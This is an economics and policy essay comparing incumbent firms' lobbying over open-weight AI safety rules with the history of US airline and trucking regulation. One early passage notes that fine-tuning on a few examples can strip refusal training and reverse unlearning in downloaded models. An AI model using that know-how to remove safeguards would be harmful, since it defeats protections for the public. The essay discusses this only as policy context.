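# Open-weight AI models, incumbent lobbying and frontier safety rules, compared with airlines, trucking and telephones

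## Why a new rival changes what leading firms ask of regulators

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed partner's. From 2023 to 2026, developers of both kinds of model argued with governments and each other over whether safety rules should apply to open-weight models. By 2026 the argument also covered Chinese releases such as Kimi K3. Decades earlier, American airlines, trucking companies and the telephone monopoly had also taken their case to regulators when they faced cheaper rivals, often citing safety among their reasons.

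Since the 1970s, economists have studied why an incumbent, a firm with an established leading position, would ask for a rule that costs it money. Most of their answers concern the rule's effect on everyone else in the market. To extend those answers to AI, we need to know what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights, because that determines which rules can apply to an open-weight model.

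### Released weights and frontier safety rules

Once a developer posts a model's weights, people can copy the files to their own machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against open release of the most capable systems, notes that a company hosting a model can monitor use, limit how fast a customer sends requests, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards and shut the model down, but can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Other people can modify that copy, connect it to software tools, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. Many open-weight models are modified and shared several times in several countries, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes their spread as irreversible. A court could order the original developer to take down its download page,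 but the copies would remain.

Safeguards are also easier to remove when someone has a full copy of the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of chosen examples, can undo the training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have tried to prevent this with "unlearning", a family of techniques meant to make a model resist harmful modification. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Filtering harmful topics out of the data before training seems to hold up better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a host can watermark whatever its model produces, but someone running the model themselves can leave the watermark off. Most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to do any of this. The concern in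 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the highly motivated few, who might also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Open release has benefits, and even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which argues for restricting it, lists many of them. Hospitals or firms can run a model privately. Researchers can reproduce each other's results and audit a model without asking permission, and speakers of languages that the big companies neglect can adapt one for themselves. Open weights also spread income and capability beyond the incumbents, a benefit that incumbents have a commercial reason to dislike.

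A frontier safety rule is a law or government procedure that places testing, reporting or security duties on developers of the most capable models. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a February 2026 summary from the sustainable-development institute IISD, reported only that a few regulatory regimes were starting to turn risk-management practices into legal requirements. Developers of both open and closed models can test them before release, but other duties are harder to apply to open-weight models. A developer can report misuse only if it can see how people use its model. Guarding weights against theft has no purpose once they are on a public website, and an open developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model after releasing it. If lawmakers exempt open-weight models, the rule misses some of the leading firms' competitors, but if they apply every duty in full, they may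 in effect forbid open release.

Where regulators draw the line between open and closed models matters commercially, and there is no natural place to draw it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a scale that runs from hosted access, through downloadable weights, to models published with their code and training data. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, but not if they make money. Under Singapore's framework, developers who call a model open-source should publish everything needed to retrain it from scratch.

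### How industries acquire regulation

Economic regulation controls who may enter a market, where they may sell and at what price. Safety regulation sets how safe a product must be, whoever supplies it. The two overlap in practice because a safety standard that some firms cannot afford to meet also keeps those firms out of the market.

In 1971 the University of Chicago economist George Stigler proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Oil import quotas were then costing American consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of half that would have pleased refiners just as much, but they had not asked for one because every newcomer to refining could have claimed a share. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will usually prefer control over entry to money. He also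 expected industries to seek direct subsidies, government help in fixing prices, and power over substitutes and complements. Butter makers, in his example, want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. His best-known statistical evidence was on the weight limits that American states set for trucks when railroads were losing freight to them.

Stigler's article qualifies its famous line by noting that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Modern exemptions for startups favor small firms in much the same way. Stigler also expected little demand for regulation in industries such as domestic service, where entry is nearly impossible to police. Open-weight models are similarly hard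 to police because anyone can copy the files, which ought to make banning them less attractive to incumbents than banning a rival airline.

Stigler described how an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, a process people now call regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. Not all of his admirers defend his claim that this happens "as a rule". An essay in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago center that bears Stigler's name, puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

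The economist Sam Peltzman amended Stigler's theory in a way that matters more for safety rules. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he kept Stigler's broad insight but dropped the absolutism, so that a rule can benefit the public and still favor established firms. Requiring drug makers to prove that new medicines are safe and effective costs a great deal, and large established companies can bear that cost more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their administrative burden drove many small banks out of the market. On Peltzman's version, a rule that benefits big firms may or may not harm the public.

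### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler explained what industries want from the state. Later work showed how one firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs along with everyone else's.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways a firm can hurt a competitor. It can cut its prices below cost until the rival gives up, losing money now in the hope of recovering it later, or it can raise the rival's costs. Raising a rival's costs is profitable immediately, even if the rival never leaves the market, because a rival with higher costs produces less and leaves room to raise prices or take customers. Government rules are one of several ways to do this. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Another is an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs for the dominant firms, but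 more for small competitors that used more labor.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones, and it yields a sufficient condition for the tactic to pay:

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (rise in leader's average cost) > 1 + e / (f × (1 − s))

Suppose buyers' demand and rivals' supply respond equally strongly to price. A leader with 80 percent of the market then gains from a rule if it raises rivals' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, by more than six times as much as the leader's own average cost. At 50 percent, the multiple falls to three. Small competitors have little effect on the market price, so raising their costs does little for the leader. As they grow, the leader gains more from the same rule, so a firm that saw no benefit in regulation when it had almost the whole market may see one later, even if its views have not changed.

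*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, explains that much of the older theory dealt with costs that rise with each unit sold, and extends it to costs a firm pays once, however much it sells. A firm's size matters most for these fixed costs. In the model in *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024), a rule costs every firm the same amount. The least productive firms close and the survivors take their customers, which leaves large firms better off overall. If the rule raises only per-unit costs, no firm in the model lobbies for it.

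Their evidence comes from American lobbying disclosures. They classified a sample of reports by hand, trained an algorithm to recognize whether a firm wanted stricter or looser rules, and applied it to more than 20,000 reports, with 86 to 87 percent accuracy. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales was associated with a 12-point rise in the probability of supporting the stricter rule, as Macedoni and Weinberger reported in a later summary. The gap was wider in concentrated industries. They checked whether large firms were instead trying to shape the rules, advertise their quality or improve their reputations, and the link between size and support held each time. The finding is still a correlation based on short and often vague filings, and firms with heavy debts or specialized equipment tended to oppose new rules whatever their size.

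Robert Gulotty makes a similar argument about trade in *Narrowing the Channel* (2020). Tariffs fall hardest on big exporters because they grow with the volume of goods, while a testing or registration fee is the same for one unit as for a million and so weighs more on small exporters. Gulotty finds that large multinationals backed testing and registration requirements in American toy safety law and in the European Union's chemicals regulation.

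Kennard (2020) shows in *The Enemy of My Enemy* that per-unit costs can produce the same split if they fall unevenly. Climate rules move market share toward the firms that can adapt most cheaply. In Kennard's example, Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a state renewable energy standard in 2004. The standard ended up burdening Xcel's competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than Xcel, and Xcel gained customers. By 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter standard.

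Kennard also models competition from foreign firms that are exempt from the rule. In the model, a leader with three domestic competitors and no foreign ones gains from a stricter rule if its cost per unit from the rule is at most 75 percent of the other three's average. With six exempt foreign sellers in the market, that threshold falls to 30 percent. Kennard stresses that leading firms can still support a stricter rule when they face exempt rivals, but they need a much larger cost advantage over their domestic competitors.

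### An invented example

This example uses made-up figures. A firm sells 100 units at a margin of 4 each and earns 400. Its rivals sell 30 units between them. A proposed safety rule would cost the firm 100.

| What the government does | Firm's sales | Cost of the rule | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans the rivals and puts no rule on the firm | 130 | 0 | 520 |
| Applies the rule to everyone, and the rivals close | 130 | 100 | 420 |
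| Does nothing | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Applies the rule to the firm only, and the rivals take 20 of its customers | 80 | 100 | 220 |

A firm that cared only about profit would therefore most want regulators to keep the rival or its product out of the market (exclusion). Its second choice would be for its rivals to face the same rule it does (extension). Its third would be no rule, and its last would be a rule that doesn't cover its rivals.

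The 20-point advantage of extension over no rule depends on the rivals closing. If they all pay for compliance and carry on, the firm earns 300 and would have been better off with no rule. It needs to pick up at least 25 of the 30 units to break even. But if the firm already spends the 100 on safety voluntarily, because its customers or staff expect it, it earns 300 without a law and 420 with one, so it has a clear reason to ask for the law.

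The example also shows how a new rival changes what a firm asks for. With no competitors, the rule would take the firm from 400 to 300, so it would have good reason to resist. If the rule would drive out small rivals, the firm might become its strongest supporter. If a cheap rival then arrives beyond the rule's reach, the firm is left at 220. It can ask for extension or exclusion. If neither is available, it can ask for relaxation, a loosening of its own rules so that it can compete, which would lift it to 320 even if the lost customers never return. A lobbyist could make all of these requests for the same company within a decade, citing safety each time.

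If the rivals also earn 4 a unit, an exemption raises their earnings from 120 to 200, so they will defend it as hard as the leader attacks it. In the model built by Qiu and colleagues, a developer that opens its model gives up most of its direct revenue and gains reputation in return. That suits developers with weaker models better than those in the lead, which matches actual releases, where closed models have been several months ahead of open ones. Companies that sell computer chips or cloud hosting also have a stake, because they gain from open-weight models roughly as Stigler's butter makers gain from bread.

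### Bootleggers and Baptists

This arithmetic does not depend on anyone lying, and it leaves out the people who support the rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle described how these people and the firms that profit from a rule end up on the same side. As a government economist reviewing regulations at the Council on Wage and Price Stability in the 1970s, he expected industry to welcome help in getting rid of costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid that the reviewers would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, an article he wrote in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains the alliance using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor, support them because the laws close their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists supply the public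 reason, and a politician who votes for the law pleases both groups.

Yandle thought the habit of seeking protective rules was ancient. His example was London's weavers, who got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth to match the London dimensions. His theory also explains why firms ask for looser rules. When technology changes, they can find themselves "hamstrung by the very rules that protected them", and they start asking for relief.

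In 1999, Yandle reported in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that scholars had used the idea to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. That breadth is a reason for some caution, since almost any law has both sincere supporters and people who profit from it.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that argues against new AI regulation, applies the bootleggers and Baptists theory to AI. Its Baptists are the people who warn about AI risk, and it grants that many of them are undoubtedly sincere. Its bootleggers are the leading developers, who are under pressure from cheaper competitors. It also allows that some companies join in because they expect harsher rules if they stay away, not because they want to hurt a rival. The essay reaches its conclusion "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". The theory can predict who will support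 a safety rule and who will gain from it, but it doesn't cover whether the product is dangerous. Anyone who uses the theory to argue against a particular rule has to settle that question some other way.

### Motive and truth

The tobacco law of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes and imposed costly testing and reporting. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it, while smaller manufacturers fought it and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Macedoni and Weinberger use it as their opening example of a large firm gaining from regulation. Because cigarettes kill people, the law also had a public health justification that didn't depend on Philip Morris's interests.

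A commercial motive makes a company's word weaker evidence. If a firm would call its rival's product dangerous whether or not it was, hearing the firm say so should leave a listener neither more nor less worried than before. The listener needs evidence that would have come out differently if the claim were false, and that evidence is equally strong no matter who first raised the subject. The same reasoning applies to a company that sells open-weight models, or the chips they run on, when it says the models are safe.

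Four questions help to sort out any episode of this kind, whichever side a company is on:

1. What did the incumbents want before the rival came, and what did they want after?
2. Would they bear the rule themselves?
3. Did anyone without a stake test the safety claim?
4. Was a narrower remedy available?

A company that changes its position on regulation after a rival arrives deserves only limited suspicion, because the rival's product may bring a new danger. A powerful model that anyone can download becomes a competitor and a possible hazard on the same day. If the company wants limits on a cheap rival's model but not on equally capable models like its own, it should explain what makes the rival's more dangerous. One possible explanation is that nobody can recall weights once they are released.

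A firm's willingness to bear the rule itself distinguishes extension from exclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The firm in the invented example willingly bears the rule and earns 420. Support means more when the rivals could also afford to comply, because the firm would then be giving up 100 and gaining only safety.

Only the question about independent tests bears directly on whether the claim is true. Hardly anyone is free of every interest, since academics have grants, think tanks have donors, and a regulator may have a budget to defend. A tester is independent enough if they could have reported the opposite result without losing anything.

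Even a true claim may not justify the remedy proposed with it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep only the most capable tier of systems off open release and leave the two tiers below it alone, which is much narrower than a general ban. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would go further and mostly do without new statutes, arguing that rules written for one technology entrench incumbents and that the ordinary law of fraud and injury can already deal with the harm. That law applies after the harm is done and requires a defendant who can be found, so it would be a reasonable remedy when a chatbot defames a customer but would do much less about a stranger abroad who has stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model.

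## Airline regulation and United's break with the other airlines

For forty years, American airlines had the kind of protection the firm in the invented example would have wanted most. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), a federal agency created in 1938, decided who could sell flights between states, which routes each airline flew and what it charged. In 1977, a year before Congress voted to close the Board, most of the leading airlines still defended it, but United, the largest, had already changed sides.

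### How the Board kept newcomers out

An airline needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" for the routes it wanted to fly. Airlines already operating in the summer of 1938 got theirs automatically, but later applicants had to prove that the public needed the service. According to a Washington Monthly essay that defends the system, the Board first estimated how many airlines a route could profitably support, and if it saw room for another, it chose among the applicants. The Board set fares to give the industry a 12 percent return on investment, assuming planes were 55 percent full. An airline generally could not cut a fare unless the others on the route did the same.

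The Board admitted no new trunk airlines, the carriers that flew the major interstate routes, between 1938 and 1976, according to the economist Elizabeth Bailey in *Air Transportation Deregulation*. *Airline Deregulation*, a 1978 paper by Thomas Ascik for the conservative Heritage Foundation, counted 79 applications for trunk certificates since 1950 and no approvals. Air traffic had meanwhile grown to more than 240 times its 1938 level. In a 1998 article for FindLaw, a former Transportation Department official calculated that the 16 trunk airlines of 1938 had become ten by 1978, and that those ten held 90 percent of the market. Eighty-six smaller airlines did start up, but only on the routes the trunks left to them.

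Michael Levine, a former lawyer at the Board, described some of its odder methods in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976). After the Second World War, veterans who had learned to fly in the military started airlines. The Board required these airlines to be irregular, which meant that they could not keep a fixed schedule or present themselves to the public as regular carriers. In 1966 a charter company, World Airways, applied to fly from coast to coast for $79. The Board gave the application low priority, left it unheard for three years and then dismissed it under a rule that any application unheard for three years was moot. Levine and an airline economist had calculated that World would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment. When World applied again at $89, the usual fare was $174.

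The airlines had asked for this system. Levine noted that a lawyer for their trade body, the Air Transport Association, drafted the 1938 law. Their case was mainly financial, since about half the capital invested in commercial aviation had been lost by then. But according to the Washington Monthly essay, unprofitable airlines also had trouble maintaining their existing planes, and this link between profit and maintenance came up again in the 1970s. In a second article, *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), Levine considered whether the industry had believed its own argument in 1938 or had only wanted a cartel. He concluded that the motive made no difference to the outcome, because Congress accepted the argument either way.

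### Cheap flights outside the Board's control

The Board had no power over the fares and routes of airlines that flew within one state. California and Texas were large enough for such airlines to do well, so people could compare their fares with the Board's. Bailey credits studies by Levine in 1965 and William Jordan in 1970 with showing that the California airlines charged about half as much as the regulated ones, flew fuller planes and generally made money. Airline planners had considered the route between Los Angeles and San Francisco fully developed, but after the intrastate airlines entered it, traffic grew much faster than on similar routes served only by regulated airlines.

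In 1974 a passenger paid $18.75 to fly the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles on Pacific Southwest Airlines, while flying the 399 miles between Boston and Washington on a regulated airline cost $41.67. Senator Edward Kennedy made these fares famous in his 1975 hearings on the Board. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, prepared the hearings for him. They covered whether fares were too high, whether the Board had blocked entry and whether reform would hurt small towns.

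Kennedy's investigators then checked whether the northeastern route cost more to fly. The two routes carried similar numbers of passengers, about 915,000 in California and 981,000 in the Northeast. Data from the Federal Aviation Administration, the government's aviation safety agency, showed no extra cost from the weather. The fare gap was $20 to $30 on most routes, and when the investigators asked the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, to study it, the association could account for only about $6. Most of the difference came from how many seats the airlines put in their planes and what share they sold. American put 121 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and sold 55 percent of them, so it carried about 67 people. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in the same model and sold 60 percent, so it carried about 95. The association had a strong interest in explaining more of the gap, so its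 failure to do so is stronger evidence than the fares alone.

Opponents replied that the intrastate airlines had picked easy markets, flying short, busy routes in one region with no duty to serve small places. Lamar Muse, the president of Southwest Airlines, which then flew only within Texas, answered this in a 1977 public debate with other airline executives and Kennedy, published as *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977). He said people had told him that low fares would fail outside the biggest cities. Southwest then began flying to the Rio Grande Valley, where traffic rose from 123,000 passengers in 1974 to 500,000 in 1976.

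The regulated airlines also said that high fares on busy routes paid for money-losing flights to small towns. Kennedy's staff asked them which routes were subsidizing which, went through several companies' books and found no significant subsidy. Albert Casey, the president of American, offered one example. American carried passengers from San Diego to Los Angeles for about $12, less than the full cost, because those passengers went on to buy tickets on its profitable flights to Chicago and New York. American would have had the same sound business reason to fly the route without the Board.

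The intrastate airlines also provided some evidence on safety, since they flew the same jets as the big airlines under the same FAA safety rules. Edwin Colodny, the president of Allegheny Airlines, said that Texas had shown how "cut-rate labor" could drag down wages. Muse answered that Southwest paid new first officers $800 a month, compared with $750 at Allegheny, and paid its captains $57,000 a year. He said Southwest saved money by using its equipment and facilities more intensively. It moved 28,000 passengers a month through each gate lounge, while American averaged 9,000 at Dallas-Fort Worth. The savings seemed to come from seats and gates rather than from pilots or maintenance.

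### What the airlines asked for in 1977

By 1977, most of the trunk airlines wanted more freedom for themselves and continued limits on everyone else. An industry spokesman said it wanted more flexibility over prices but no freedom to change routes, according to *The Effects of Airline Regulation* (1984), an article by the economist Christine Chmura for FEE, a free-market foundation. The president of TWA proposed letting airlines raise or lower fares by up to 15 percent a year and delaying other changes until someone could show that they would not endanger the air system. President Carter pressed Congress for automatic entry to routes, so that the threat of a new competitor would stop airlines from abusing their freedom over prices.

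*Airlines fly different directions on deregulation* (1977) reports the reasons other executives gave the Senate for caution. The chairman of Western called regulation essential to a dependable service, and the chairman of National thought the existing law was sound. Eastern's president, Frank Borman, wanted change but warned that the proposed bills might create "another railroad industry", with worn-out equipment that companies could not afford to replace. Earlier, airline officials had predicted that deregulation would bankrupt Eastern, Pan American and TWA within months.

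In May 1977, Senator Daniel Inouye told the pilots' union that eight trunk airlines had warned his committee that only a few could survive a free-for-all. He also mentioned testimony predicting 50,000 to 70,000 layoffs. His objections concerned fares, service to medium-sized cities and jobs. Senator Spark Matsunaga put the speech into the Congressional Record in *Airline Reform* (1977).

Casey of American argued that airlines needed order and stability to justify buying aircraft. He said American would need $2.5 billion over eight years to replace old planes and expand, and that the large insurance companies that used to lend the money had stopped because they did not know what Congress would do. When an audience member asked whether American could survive the bill, he replied, "American Airlines will whip Allegheny."

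Casey had just threatened Colodny's airline, Allegheny. Colodny then said he would write the law to keep American, United, Northwest and Delta from getting any new routes for at least five years. Earlier in the debate he had said that the regional airlines did not oppose competition. His proposal would have put no restriction on Allegheny. It may have been a fair precaution against bigger companies with more cash, but it would also have protected Allegheny from the competitors it feared most.

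The trunk airlines could argue more convincingly than Colodny that the rule bound them too, because the Board also controlled their fares and routes and had refused many of their requests. But the rule only limited what they could do, while it shut newcomers out of the trunk business entirely. Airlines operating in 1938 had received their certificates automatically, and no later applicant could get a trunk certificate.

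Safety came up only briefly in the debate. When the moderator said he assumed everyone agreed that safety was the FAA's responsibility, Casey disagreed. He said that airline managements had set far tougher standards than the FAA on retraining, backup equipment and rest periods, and that safety depended on management's commitment. He did not say that competition would make flying dangerous, but his answer contains the most serious safety argument against the bill. If airlines were spending more on safety than the government required, and could do so because the Board kept fares up, they might cut back to the legal minimum in a price war. Washington Monthly's essay partly supports this, listing safety among the things airlines competed on when they could not compete on price.

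### Why United changed sides

In September 1976, according to Chmura, United blamed the Board for its instability and said that it did not fear deregulation. Continental and Airwest, a regional airline, had joined it by June 1977. Accounts differ, however, and a reference article from EBSCO describes every other trunk airline as opposing deregulation, openly or tacitly, which would include Delta, American, Eastern and TWA.

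Chmura called the reason for the change uncertain. One likely cause is that the Board favored smaller airlines when it awarded routes, as Washington Monthly's essay describes. United had 19.9 percent of the market in 1978, ahead of American with 14.2 percent and Delta with 12.3 percent. The Board's route policy kept newcomers away from United but also gave United fewer chances to grow.

The protection was not worth much by then either. The Board aimed for a 12 percent return, but the airlines earned an average of 3.6 percent over the five years before Ascik wrote. Because they could not compete on fares, they competed by adding flights, and flew planes nearly half empty. Chmura argued that rising wages had taken much of the remaining benefit. She thought existing airlines stood to lose about as much from keeping the system as from ending it, which would help explain why a well-placed company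 might risk deregulation.

United also had low debt and a strong cash position, according to Colodny, who said the same of American, Delta and Northwest. TIME's *Flying the Crowded Skies*, written while the bill was in the House, reported that lenders would tend to favor the bigger, richer airlines because those stood to gain most from deregulation. But American had the same advantages and opposed the bill, so size and cash cannot fully explain United's position.

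The Senate bill that United's side supported treated United worse than its smaller competitors. During the first years, newcomers could automatically enter only a limited number of the routes served by the small local airlines and the sixth- to tenth-largest airlines. The bill set no such limit for the five largest, which were United, American, Eastern, Delta and TWA. Those terms make more sense for a company that expected to enter its rivals' routes more than they entered its own than for one that only wanted protection.

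Ten years after United changed its position, its parent company lost $103 million in a single quarter during a fare war. Its chairman, Richard Ferris, was willing to compete because he expected to win. He still thought United could do "a lot of things better and cheaper because of our size", he told the *Los Angeles Times* (*Low Fares Here to Stay, Chairman of UAL Says*, 1986). He also said it would be great to find a business where he had the monopoly.

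United's allies had quite different reasons for supporting deregulation. Consumer advocates and economists wanted lower fares, and presidents of both parties wanted less regulation. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (2020) traces part of the movement's hostility to regulators to the New Left of the 1960s. The alliance was similar to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that it formed to remove a rule, and theirs usually form to pass one.

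Federal Express also stood to profit from deregulation. The Board had limited it to planes carrying no more than 7,500 pounds and had turned down its 1975 request to fly five larger ones, so it had to send several small planes side by side on its busiest routes. The passenger airlines were concentrating on their own bill and said nothing about cargo, so Congress deregulated the cargo airlines in November 1977. Federal Express's share price rose from $9.16 in October to $34.75 in December. The cargo law also made the passenger bill easier to pass.

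Levine concluded in his 1981 article that deregulation contradicted Stigler's theory, because Congress had imposed it on a rich and well-organized industry that fought it. He had a personal interest, having joined the Board's senior staff during the reform, and his description of the industry's opposition as unanimous overlooks United. Still, the established airlines as a group did lose, and Stigler's theory does not explain that very well. Bailey, who served on the Board in the same years, sees deregulation as the work of political entrepreneurs such as Kennedy, who won over a public that had been paying high fares without knowing it.

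### Ending the Board and keeping the safety agency

Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the Board's chairman in 1977, began loosening its rules before Congress acted. The final bill passed the House 356 to 6, according to the database Voteview, and became the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. It phased out control of entry by the end of 1981 and of fares two years later, and closed the Board at the start of 1985. Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act* explains that applicants still had to show that they were "fit, willing, and able" to run an airline, but no longer had to show that the public needed them.

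Congress could do this without touching safety because the FAA, set up in 1958, was responsible for safety, while the Board handled the economics. After 1978 the FAA continued to regulate passenger safety, pilot certification and air traffic control (Library of Congress, 2022). Kennedy made the same distinction in the 1977 debate. He wanted government out of airline economics, but thought that products such as drugs and medical devices needed some kind of agency to protect the people who used them. If a single agency had done both jobs, the airlines could have argued that weakening it would endanger passengers. Because the jobs were separate, they had to explain what the Board contributed to safety that the FAA did not.

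Nobody in the debate properly tested Casey's answer that managements went beyond the FAA's rules. Kennedy's hearings had examined fares and entry closely, with help from the FAA and even the industry's trade body, but nobody examined as closely the claim that profits paid for extra safety. The best test came afterward, when profits collapsed. In the first quarter of 1986 the 13 largest airlines had a combined operating loss of $554 million, and United was paying new pilots less than the low-fare airline People Express did. Yet the fatal accident rate kept falling in the decades after deregulation, as it had before 1978. That is good evidence that safety did not collapse, but weaker evidence that competition had no effect, because aircraft, navigation and training were all improving at the same time.

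If Casey turned out to be right and airlines cut training or equipment back to the minimum, the FAA could also raise the minimum for all of them. Congress had narrower remedies for the other objections too. For small towns, it replaced hidden subsidies with open ones. Airlines had received about $74 million in subsidy in the year before the debate, and Kennedy put the initial cost under the new plan at $15 million. The Senate bill required shaky newcomers to carry substantial liability insurance and post a bond against failing to provide the service they had sold.

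Airline deregulation is a good precedent for separating safety regulation from economic regulation, provided the safety agency can reach every supplier. An airline needs the FAA's continuing approval for its pilots and aircraft, and the agency can ground an airline that neglects safety. No regulator has similar control over downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so anyone who wants to open the AI market to all competitors while keeping strong safety rules would need a substitute for the FAA's power to ground airlines.

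The airlines that fought the Act came to support it once they had adjusted. In 1984 Colodny, whose company was by then called USAir, wrote that "re-regulation would be a step backward". In September 2025 the industry's trade association, now called Airlines for America, told the Senate that the Act had democratized air travel and that domestic fares had fallen nearly 50 percent in real terms since 1978 (A4A 2025). The Act did not cause all of that decline, since fares were already falling under the Board. Bailey cites a 2008 estimate by Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose that fares in 2005 were about 30 percent below what the Board's old formula would have produced, a difference worth about $28 billion to passengers that year.

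## Trucking regulation from 1935 to 1980

In 1935, three years before it created the Civil Aeronautics Board, Congress put interstate trucking under similar controls on entry and prices. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a federal agency, had regulated railroads since 1887, and the railroads were losing freight to trucks that it did not regulate. They had asked Congress to put truckers under the same kind of rules, which makes this one of the clearest cases of extension. By the 1970s the large trucking companies and the drivers' union, the Teamsters, were defending those rules, partly by arguing that highway safety depended on them.

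### What the railroads asked for

The United States had 700 trucks in 1904 and more than 600,000 in 1918, according to a history from the Federal Bar Association (2015). Many states responded by limiting entry and regulating rates, partly out of concern for highway safety, but in 1925 the Supreme Court stopped them from doing this to interstate trucking. By 1932 trucks carried about 9 percent of intercity freight and railroads 74 percent, measured in ton-miles. Those estimates appear in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *The Motor Carrier Act of 1935* (1965), a set of recollections by people who had drafted, administered or lobbied for the law.

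The ICC controlled what railroads charged, while truckers could set their own rates. Congress could reduce this difference by loosening the railroads' rules or by imposing similar ones on trucks. Joseph Eastman, an ICC commissioner who became Federal Coordinator of Transportation in 1933, had his staff study both options. *Sunsetting the ICC* notes that Congress chose to regulate trucks. A committee of railway executives had helped state regulators write an early bill, and Eastman kept his own draft as close as he could to the bill that succeeded it. His draft, with some changes, became the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. Eastman's research director, Charles Morgan, counted the railroads among the "ardent proponents" of regulation.

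The railroads reasonably objected that truckers benefited from public aid and had lower labor standards. Eastman's survey found that truck drivers earned 47.2 cents an hour and $24.04 a week in July 1933, which implies a week of about 51 hours. The railroads were also already subject to the kind of rules they wanted for truckers. But the ICC's methods were designed to control monopolies, as Milton Kafoglis points out in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking*, and trucking had thousands of competitors, many with a single truck. In his report, Eastman expected requirements that "small or poorly financed operators will not be able to meet", although he told Congress he did not see why regulation should put small operators out of business.

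Truckers disagreed about federal regulation. John Keeshin, who ran a large Chicago trucking company, campaigned for it and listed two lawyers for the Illinois Central Railroad among his allies. At the 1934 convention of the American Trucking Associations, the industry's trade body, the manager of a regional truckers' group said he opposed federal regulation unless truckers could get help with rates no other way. He did not want the ICC in charge, and many delegates agreed. Truckers already had an industry code under a New Deal program and hoped to use it to fix rates. According to an article for the Cato Institute, which favors deregulation, the industry turned to Congress after a constitutional challenge ended that program. Some truckers still feared that the ICC would be "railroad minded", so the commission agreed to set up a separate bureau for them.

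Safety was part of the case for the law. Policy-makers accepted that truckers desperate for business were neglecting maintenance and driving longer hours, Kafoglis wrote. Edwin Johnson, who owned trucks while he was governor of Colorado, later recalled that they were unreliable and blamed most of the trouble on unprofitable operation. But the Act dealt with these dangers directly too, by letting the ICC set drivers' qualifications and maximum hours, even for companies that hauled only their own goods and needed no permission to enter the business. The ICC also asked the Public Health Service to study driver fatigue after different periods of work and rest. The study, published in 1941, was the closest thing to an independent test of the original safety claim. It concerned how long a person should drive, and the ICC could act on that regardless of how many trucking companies there were.

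### Certificates, routes and joint rates

A new trucking company needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" from the ICC, a phrase Congress later used for airlines. Companies already operating in 1935 could get one automatically by documenting their past service. More than 80,000 operators applied, many of whom had never heard of the ICC. One Pennsylvania owner explained that she didn't think she wanted to join the ICC because she had joined the earlier New Deal program and got nothing out of it.

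Between 1940 and 1980 a newcomer had almost no chance of approval if an existing company objected, as the economist Thomas Gale Moore explains in *Trucking Deregulation*. The ICC would turn down an applicant even if nobody was offering the service, as long as a licensed trucker said it would like to carry the goods. By mid-1963 the ICC regulated 17,571 freight truckers. The comparison with 80,000 is rough because not everyone who applied in the 1930s had qualified, but Morgan attributed the continuing decline to closures, sales and mergers. In 1962 about a quarter of general freight carriers were still small, taking in $25,000 or less.

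Each certificate specified the goods a company could carry and the routes it could use. Someone licensed to haul tiles from one city to another often had no right to carry anything back. If a company with rights between Cleveland and Buffalo bought another's rights between Buffalo and Pittsburgh, it had to take freight between Cleveland and Pittsburgh through Buffalo, even though the direct road was much shorter.

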